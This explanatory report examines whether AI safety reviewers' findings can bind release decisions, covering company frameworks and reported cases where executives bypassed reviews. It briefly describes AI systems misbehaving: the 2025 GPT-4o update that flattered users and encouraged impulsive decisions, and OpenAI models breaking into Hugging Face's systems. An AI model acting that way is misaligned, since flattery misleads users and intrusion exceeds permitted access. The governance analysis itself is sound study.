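# What happens when AI safety findings are advisory rather than binding on deployment

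## What does it mean for a safety finding to be advisory?

AI companies test their models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, before releasing them. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and for safeguards that users could get around. A senior executive who took no part in the testing usually then decides whether to release the model. A safety finding is *advisory* if the law and the company's own rules both allow the decision-maker to set it aside. A *binding* finding stops the release, or puts conditions on it, unless someone other than the decision-maker lifts it.

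"Advisory" and "binding" describe who has the authority to decide, not how people act in practice. An executive who is free to reject advisory findings can still follow all of them, and a company can break a binding rule.

### From a test to a release

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. Its testers ask the model 200 questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses, and it answers 140 (70 percent) correctly. Someone has to interpret this result by judging whether it means that a novice could now do harm they couldn't do before. The company's safety panel concludes that it does, and recommends holding the release until engineers have built a filter for such questions and testers have tried and failed to break it. The chief executive then decides whether to hold the release, and the company publishes an account of the tests and the reasons for the decision.

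How reviewers interpret a test result matters more than an outsider might expect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on testing models for severe dangers, provides for "indicative thresholds", test scores fixed in advance as a sign that a model may have become dangerous. A score above the threshold does not settle the question, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership, also weighs how sound the test was and what other evidence exists. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. This process requires judgement, but it also means that reviewers can explain away a worrying score before it reaches an executive, leaving no finding to override.

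A few terms come up at every stage. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that the company can find faults before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of research on AI risk, warns that a red team that finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low, particularly if it had little time or limited access to the model. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and their results. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company defined in advance. External evaluators are private or governmental bodies outside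 the company that test its models or review its risk reports.

None of these settles who may accept the remaining risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### Degrees between advisory and binding

Safety findings differ in how much stands between an executive and a release that the finding counts against.

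| Degree | Generic example | What it takes to release anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Testers report a score and give no advice | Nothing |
| Recommendation | A safety panel advises a month's delay | A decision to the contrary |
| Comply or explain | An executive who rejects the panel's advice must publish the reasons | A reason fit for print |
| Company's own threshold | Company policy forbids releasing a model above a set danger level without a given safeguard | A waiver, a new policy, a milder reading of the test, or a breach |
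| Internal veto | A committee of the company's board can hold a release | The committee's consent |
| Legal veto | A regulator must license the model | The regulator's consent, a court ruling, or breaking the law |

Information, recommendations and comply-or-explain rules are advisory because they leave the executive free to deploy. The two vetoes are binding, and a company's own threshold can be either, depending on who may waive or rewrite it.

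Actual arrangements often combine several degrees of binding force. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a framework in which the chip maker NVIDIA scores models for risk from 1 to 5. The head of the business unit must approve models at level 4, and an independent committee must approve those at level 5. OpenAI has a panel that only makes recommendations, but according to the company's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published before the 2025 Paris AI summit, a committee of its board has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove content from Facebook and Instagram or leave it up. As Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains, the board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations on general policy do not.

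Laws can also regulate safety without letting a finding block deployment. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, and this duty to publish is closer to a comply-or-explain rule than to a licensing requirement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice.

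*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines how far a company could bind itself by contract to an ethics board's decisions. A company and a separately incorporated board can agree that the board's decisions are binding, with penalties for ignoring them. The board still cannot force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override a decision, for instance if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. An ethics board inside the company is weaker, because making its decisions legally binding is very difficult and may be impossible. When the paper was written, the only ethics board with binding powers was Meta's, and its powers covered posts on social media.

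Yet a company can face serious pressure for rejecting advice even when no contract requires it to comply. Schuett and colleagues note that board members can publish their decision or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. These pressures work only if people outside the discussions learn what the advice was.

### Rules that the company can rewrite

A rule can bind on paper and still be advisory in practice if the party it binds can change it. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 as the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. Anthropic undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the original policy allowed the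 company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version also allowed this if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic never publicly invoked a pause under this rule. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that drops the pause commitment and turns some of the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place. It mainly argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its influence on safety.

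Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". He argues against rigid commitments because nobody can write good ones years ahead. A bad one diverts safety staff to measures that take a lot of effort and add little protection, and people who find a rule unreasonable start to follow only its letter. He also argues that the old policy influenced the company's behavior without being ironclad. Many departments worked together to make models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards, because falling short of a public standard would have been embarrassing.

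That last point explains why a revisable rule can matter a great deal, but it does not make the rule binding. The disagreement is about whether to trust the company's judgement on the day it revises the rule, when the pressure to release is likely to be strongest. Williams and Freund somewhat reluctantly side with Karnofsky. They prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise they already doubted Anthropic would keep. They also expect that a published report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying deployment would provoke less reaction than a broken promise to pause.

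How firmly a safety policy binds a company depends partly on who can change it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes and the board approves them, after consulting a separate trust that helps oversee the company. The policy can therefore restrain the chief executive if the board is willing to refuse changes, but it cannot restrain a company whose executives and board agree. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

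A company can also avoid a binding rule without rewriting it, by not declaring that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic said one reason it changed its policy was that the old one gave it an incentive to do this, because a declaration would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict rule about decisions therefore shifts the pressure to the people who interpret the tests.

### Five outcomes

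The invented company planned to release its model on June 1, and its panel advised waiting for a filter that testers could not break. The company has *heeded* the advice if the chief executive waits until August to release the model with such a filter, because the advice changed the decision. It has *partly heeded* the advice if the model goes out on June 1 with a filter that nobody has tried to break. The decision is an *override* if the chief executive reads the advice, judges the risk acceptable and releases the model unchanged.

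In the remaining two outcomes, the executive has no advice to reject. If the company's rules require the panel's review but the chief executive announces the release while the panel is still reading the test results, the executive has *bypassed* the panel. If managers class the model as a minor update, which the rules exempt from review, and nobody asks the panel, the advice was *never sought*. The difference between the two cases is whether the rules required a review, so a company can turn bypasses into cases of advice never sought by exempting more models, without changing what it does.

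If the panel recommends release and the executive releases, the advice has changed nothing. Counting such cases as heeded advice could make a company that ignores objections look compliant. Only findings that go against the executive's plan can show whether the executive follows advice. Even then, outsiders can be misled, since a chief executive who postpones a launch because the product is late may credit the safety panel.

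### Why a list of known overrides gives no override rate

Overrides usually come to light when someone is angry enough to leak, resign or sue. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Schuett and colleagues recount that the bypass drew notice when nine of the board's eleven members resigned. If Axon had consulted the board and quietly dropped the idea, there would probably have been nothing to report. Outsiders also wouldn't notice a six-week launch delay if nobody had announced the date.

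Companies choose which examples of their compliance to publicise. OpenAI's 2025 update on its commitments lists red-teaming programmes, system cards and agreements with government testers, but not how many recommendations the company declined. Companies' accounts of how they kept public pledges, such as those they made at the White House in 2023, may be similarly selective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remained limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audits exist.

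In a hypothetical example, safety reviewers in each of two industries object to 100 releases. Staff in the leaky industry talk to journalists, and staff in the secretive one rarely do. For simplicity, every objection ends in either an override or full compliance.

| | Leaky industry | Secretive industry |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides | 8 | 60 |
| Objections heeded | 92 | 40 |
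| Overrides that become public | 6 | 6 |
| Heeded objections that become public | 2 | 2 |
| True override rate | 8% | 60% |

A researcher who collects every public case finds eight in each industry, six overrides and two objections that were heeded. That suggests an override rate of 75 percent, which is wrong for both industries. The number of known overrides equals the number of objections multiplied by the share that executives override and the share of those overrides that become public. A list of public cases gives only the product. The public rate can also be too low. If companies in the secretive industry publicised 18 of the 40 objections they heeded, the public record would show six overrides in 24 cases, or 25 percent, when the true rate is 60 percent.

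A list of known overrides shows that they happen and how, and it sets a minimum for their number. Calculating the override rate requires a complete log of objections and their outcomes. Even that log would omit decisions on which nobody sought advice, so a company could lower its rate by asking for advice less often.

Meta publicly answers every recommendation from its Oversight Board, which comes close to such a log for content policy. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company has committed to implementing, or to exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80 percent of 326 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives 74 percent of 317, including work still in progress and work that Meta says it already does. Both figures can overstate the board's influence, because exploring feasibility may not lead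 to implementation and advice to do what Meta already does changes nothing. Of the 89 recommendations that Meta sorted by status for the second half of 2025, 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term, and two would get no further updates. Meta had followed between about a quarter and nearly all of that advice, depending on how one counts the 66 that were in progress or long-term.

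## Who has the final say under the companies' own rules?

At most large AI companies, senior executives decide whether to release a model, and its safety reviewers work for them. OpenAI has published an unusually full account of who holds which power, so this section starts with its rules.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. That version also set up a dedicated preparedness team, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. OpenAI issued version 2 in April 2025 and was still applying it in September 2026, when it assessed a model called Astra.

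Under version 2, staff run automated tests on a new model and send the group a Capabilities Report. If the model may have crossed a capability threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could still contribute to severe harm, the protection against each, how well those protections work and what risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

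Every recommendation from the group goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk, and appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair, a post meant to rotate, settles anything the group cannot. Under these rules, a chief executive who disliked the group's advice could reject it and choose different advisers within a year, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

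OpenAI's framework also allows leadership to decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Read narrowly, this only stops the group from blocking a launch by never finishing its review. But the wording is broad enough to let a chief executive in a hurry bypass the group by not waiting for a review.

The group has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a given ability could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. This second power could stop managers from exempting a model to avoid unwelcome advice, but only if someone brings the case to the group.

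The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. This requirement can block a release, but the group's assessment of whether the safeguards are sufficient is advisory, and leadership may reject it. An executive who disagrees with the group can therefore conclude that the safeguards are good enough, without breaking the rule or asking for a waiver.

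The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations, and leadership again decides. Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework. That power drew attention in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, the executives who receive the evidence have the authority to reorganize the staff who produce it.

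### Can the board stop a release?

The chief executive answers to the board, which has a Safety and Security Committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision or order a different course belongs to the board as a whole.

Other descriptions of the committee's power differ from this one and from each other. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, the same year its chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee. The company announced then that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, used softer language in an interview published by Fortune (2025),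 saying that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

The strongest version comes from OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general, which let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment of those agreements by staff of two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, adds that the committee is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions.

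If the committee can only request a delay, its findings are advisory, because the chief executive may refuse and the committee then has to persuade a board on which the chief executive sits. Its findings are binding if the release needs its approval. Outsiders can't tell which power the committee has without reading the contract.

In the 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said that the company had not pushed back.

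This sworn testimony from Kolter, who chaired the committee, is the best public evidence that OpenAI's leadership has accepted a safety objection from above. His reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, a step that the Preparedness Framework doesn't describe. But his quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the length of the delays or what changed during them. The number of releases the committee reviewed is also unknown, so two requests could be a large or small share of the difficult cases. Nobody resisted the requests, so it remains unknown whether a request from the committee binds the chief executive.

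The informal delays may be the more interesting part of the testimony, because a committee can delay a launch without objecting to it, simply by not finishing its review until it has the data. The Safety Advisory Group can't do this, because leadership can proceed without the group.

### What OpenAI's 2026 document changes

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, changes very little about who decides. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document refers readers to it for details of how the company governs deployment. It says OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but it doesn't name the person who decides what is acceptable.

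The document adds a requirement that OpenAI record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would stop holding. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate". In the European Union, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees these risks. OpenAI must present important changes to the document to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval. It must also publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

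Not For Private Gain calls the 2026 document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. It points out that OpenAI can face penalties under California law for failing to follow the newer document, but that several of the stricter promises appear only in the older one. These include the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold and the group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards suffice. The newer document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases externally, and says only that the company "may" seek outside expertise.

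That criticism is mostly fair, though the 2026 document covers a broader range of risks. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the older framework leaves to other policies. But neither document obliges the chief executive to follow the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so rejecting it would not in itself breach either one.

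In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the older framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and early tests had suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. The changes described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, security and evidence that models behave as intended during training. OpenAI announced no change to who makes the final decision.

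### How other companies divide the decision

Other developers' frameworks from 2025 also keep the decision inside the company, but they differ in how many people must agree. Anthropic and Google have since revised theirs.

| Company and date of rules | Who reviews or advises | Who decides or approves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff, and usually outside experts when the stakes are high | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
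| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare a response plan | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields as needed | A leadership team |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model and recommend how to deploy it | Executive officers or their delegates |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its safety policy. Under the 2025 rules, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model was below a capability threshold and whether to deploy it. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision, the underlying report and any feedback, including objections, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can elect a majority of the company's directors. The two executives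 did not need consent from the board or the trust to deploy the model. OpenAI's framework does not require objections to be shared along with the decision.

The trust's influence is therefore indirect. It can choose directors who would restrain or replace a chief executive, but it does not vote on individual models. The two executives cannot loosen Anthropic's policy by themselves, because the board must approve changes to it.

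Google DeepMind's arrangement comes closest to an internal veto. Its 2025 framework required company councils to approve the response plan for a dangerous model, so they could also refuse it. How much this restrains the company depends on who sits on the councils and whether senior executives can overrule them. Microsoft divides the roles more plainly, in a way closer to OpenAI's. Staff make the case for deploying a model safely, and executive officers or their delegates decide.

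xAI, the developer of the Grok models, divided responsibility by type of risk. In its August 2025 framework the company said it intended to name an owner for each of several areas, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. That establishes who should work on a danger, but not who may release a model when the owner of that danger objects.

A board's power to reverse an executive also depends on who chooses the board. Meta's directors can object to a release, as any company's can, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace them.

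### Could an outsider learn that advice was rejected?

Suppose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate, and the chief executive releases the model unchanged. OpenAI has promised to document the reports the group received and the group's decision and reasoning. The framework doesn't require the chief executive to reply to the group in writing.

At least for major releases, OpenAI undertakes to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of danger, its "reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". For a model above the High threshold, it also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarize this information to protect safety or intellectual property. The public should therefore learn why OpenAI released a model, but OpenAI need not disclose that the group advised against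 it. On a literal reading, an objection that failed to stop a release was not decisive in the decision to deploy. This resembles a comply-or-explain rule, except that readers cannot see whether the group gave any advice.

Employees are better placed to discover the disagreement. They may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and could compare it with the published system card. OpenAI also has a policy that lets staff report violations of the framework or concerns about how the company is applying it. But because the rules let leadership reject the group's advice, an employee could report an override only as a concern about leadership's judgement, not as a violation.

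People outside the company must therefore rely on leaks, lawsuits, questions from regulators and voluntary disclosure for information. A lawsuit revealed the committee's two requests for delay six months after its chair declined to discuss the matter with a reporter.

Ordinary publication can leave out what a company's safety advisers thought, as OpenAI's account of the Astra decision does. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is asked to make this judgement. The post gives a good deal of evidence, including that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model.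 But it mentions neither the advisory group nor the Safety and Security Committee, so readers cannot tell from it whether the advisers agreed, had reservations or took part.

Companies can disclose more when they want to. Later that month OpenAI postponed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and attributed the delay to concerns raised by its researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was disclosing advice it had followed, and nothing in the framework would have required an equally frank statement if it had released the model anyway.

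Anthropic's published promises also cover its methods more than its internal disagreements. For example, the company has promised to check a sample of its training data against the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and to describe the checking process in its risk reports. Outsiders can use this to judge how the company works, but not to find out whether a reviewer opposed a particular release.

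### The case for an executive decision

The companies' frameworks contain little explicit argument for giving executives the last word, but OpenAI's rules suggest several reasons. One is that the person who decides on a release also controls the staff and money for safeguards. If the advisers ask for a stronger filter, the chief executive can assign engineers to build it and hold the launch until they finish. If a committee decided on releases instead, it could demand work it cannot fund, and managers could blame it for the delay.

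An executive can also weigh considerations outside the advisers' remit. The Safety Advisory Group assesses a few kinds of severe harm and isn't responsible for people who lose something when a release is late or restricted. In its account of Astra, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems against attack. Somebody has to decide how much disruption to accept, and a panel whose only task is to prevent catastrophes may give it too little weight.

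Another argument against a veto is that the group has to work from imperfect tests and reaches its conclusions through what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". With a veto, the group could block a launch even if its advisers had little confidence in their conclusion. A divided or slow committee could also stop a launch by failing to decide, which is presumably why OpenAI ruled out a filibuster. Holden Karnofsky argues for flexible commitments at Anthropic out of a similar worry that rules may turn out to fit the facts badly.

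These are good reasons to let an executive weigh safety advice against other considerations, but weaker reasons to let the same executive appoint the advisers. They also don't justify keeping the advice private, because an executive who had to publish the group's recommendation alongside the decision could still overrule it.

The argument from accountability also needs someone who can hold the executive to account. At OpenAI that is mainly the Safety and Security Committee, whose part-time members rely on company leadership to brief them about safety tests before major releases. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the nonprofit the committee belongs to had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter was also the only director of the nonprofit who did not sit on the company's board, so the other members of his committee help run the company whose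 releases they may have to delay.

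## When a company's own reviewers objected, what did its executives do?

Most of what outsiders know about internal disputes over AI releases concerns OpenAI. Several of its former employees have spoken to reporters, and some of its past and present leaders testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026. The known cases therefore can't show which company treats its reviewers best.

### Three GPT-4 features, one approval

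The earliest cases involve the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and was building its models into the Bing search engine. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", a phrase that seems to cover Bing. They set up the procedures in 2021 and used them on several models, including GPT-4.

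In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the panel had approved only one. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told the story in a book excerpt that *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes. It is unclear whether the panel had rejected the other two or not yet considered them, and whether OpenAI released them anyway.

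Without those facts, nobody can call this an override. The chief executive misreported the panel's advice to the directors who supervised him. They could have reversed a decision to ignore the panel, but they had no reason to while they believed it had agreed. The altered risk review of Google's chatbot Bard raises a similar problem.

Toner said in 2024 that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when the directors raised concerns. She said the four directors who voted to fire him in November 2023 had stopped believing him. The company rehired Altman within days of the firing. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

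OpenAI also released ChatGPT in 2022 without consulting its directors, though it may not have been required to. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released it without telling them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for another of Musk's companies and has children with him, but in Hagey's account, too, the directors learned of ChatGPT only after its release.

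### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, described the episode in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted in June 2024. Some OpenAI employees believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said colleagues told him that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the Deployment Safety Board. The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users and, by his account, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

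According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's directors heard about the test by chance when an employee mentioned it to an independent director after a board meeting. Altman had attended that meeting without bringing up the test. It isn't clear when he learned of it.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft has since confirmed that it did test GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

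If Microsoft did reverse itself, the main factual dispute is over. Shaw's statement about 2023 could be true, but an approval in 2023 would not cover a test in 2022. His mention of a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it set up the joint panel's procedures in 2021. The simplest reading is that Microsoft bypassed the panel. If OpenAI also advised against the test, Microsoft overrode that advice as well.

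Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the model itself did not present a huge risk. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that she objected to the example set by skipping the review, because the company needed reliable safety habits before its models became more powerful. Her point is persuasive, because the review was supposed to establish how risky the model was. A company can't justify skipping it by assuming the risk is low, even if that assumption turns out to be right.

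The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that the chatbot's strange conversations ended up in the text that companies use to train later models, and so may have permanently affected those models. This is possible, but much harder to show than the bypass itself.

Microsoft launched the new Bing to the public in February 2023. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI, Microsoft's supplier, had warned it about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses from the early model, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. The chatbot was soon telling journalists that it wanted to be human. If Shaw is right that a review panel approved the release, Microsoft had conflicting advice, and the panel's reasoning has never become public.

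### GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. In a video deposition that jurors watched on May 6, 2026, a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Hagey's earlier account of what appears to be the same exchange identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

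Accounts differ on whether the panel then reviewed the model. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. The blogger thezvi also assumes the model skipped the panel, and thinks skipping it was defensible but lying about the lawyers' opinion was not. Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

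Murati's testimony is the better evidence because she described under oath something she had done herself. Molo was asking David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, to assume certain facts and comment on them. Schizer replied that no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he did not know whether it had happened. So the panel probably did review GPT-4 Turbo, but its conclusion is unknown, as is whether it finished before the release.

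The evidence about Altman's original statement comes from fewer people than the number of news reports suggests. The Wall Street Journal's version drew on a screenshot reportedly from Murati's own Slack channel, so that version and her testimony largely share a source. But according to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel also denied what Altman had attributed to the legal team. Murati now runs a rival company, which might give her a motive to damage Altman, but she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023.

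When asked in the deposition whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and said "not always", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. A week later, Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. This general defence doesn't address what he told Murati about the lawyers.

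The lawsuit could not settle whether a panel reviewed the model in 2023 either. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a for-profit business, and a court can rule on that claim without determining whether the review took place.

If Murati's account is right, the review took place because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had told her and could ask the company's top lawyer about it. An engineer who heard that the legal department had exempted the model would probably have moved on to the next task. If the lawyers had actually granted an exemption, releasing the model without review would not have broken any rule.

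### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the company's leaders had fixed the launch date and invited employees to a launch party before testing began. They said some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

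The staff expected the model to pass, so their complaints were about the time allowed for testing. No one has described a test result that counted against the release. Managers kept to the launch date, but they had also prepared for a bad result. In April, a representative of the preparedness team agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which was then new, that it would have limited time to analyze the results.

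The fallback plan deserves more credit than it got. It let executives act on a bad result without cancelling the launch, and people are more likely to follow advice that requires little sacrifice. But the plan depended on a clear warning within the week. The advisers would have needed time to investigate a merely puzzling result, and the timetable left them very little.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about how bad this was. A company spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. The preparedness team's representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. Both sides may be right about the facts, since a team can run every test and still have too little time to interpret the results.

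Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. It also held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work, according to Held. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that the company had delayed the voice feature until the fall because safety tests were unfinished. Management therefore overrode the complaints about the timetable but released fewer features than it had announced, though nobody has shown that the complaints were the reason.

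### Why a tester's unease lost to the numbers in 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI gave its account of the decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behavior looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't use the word sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

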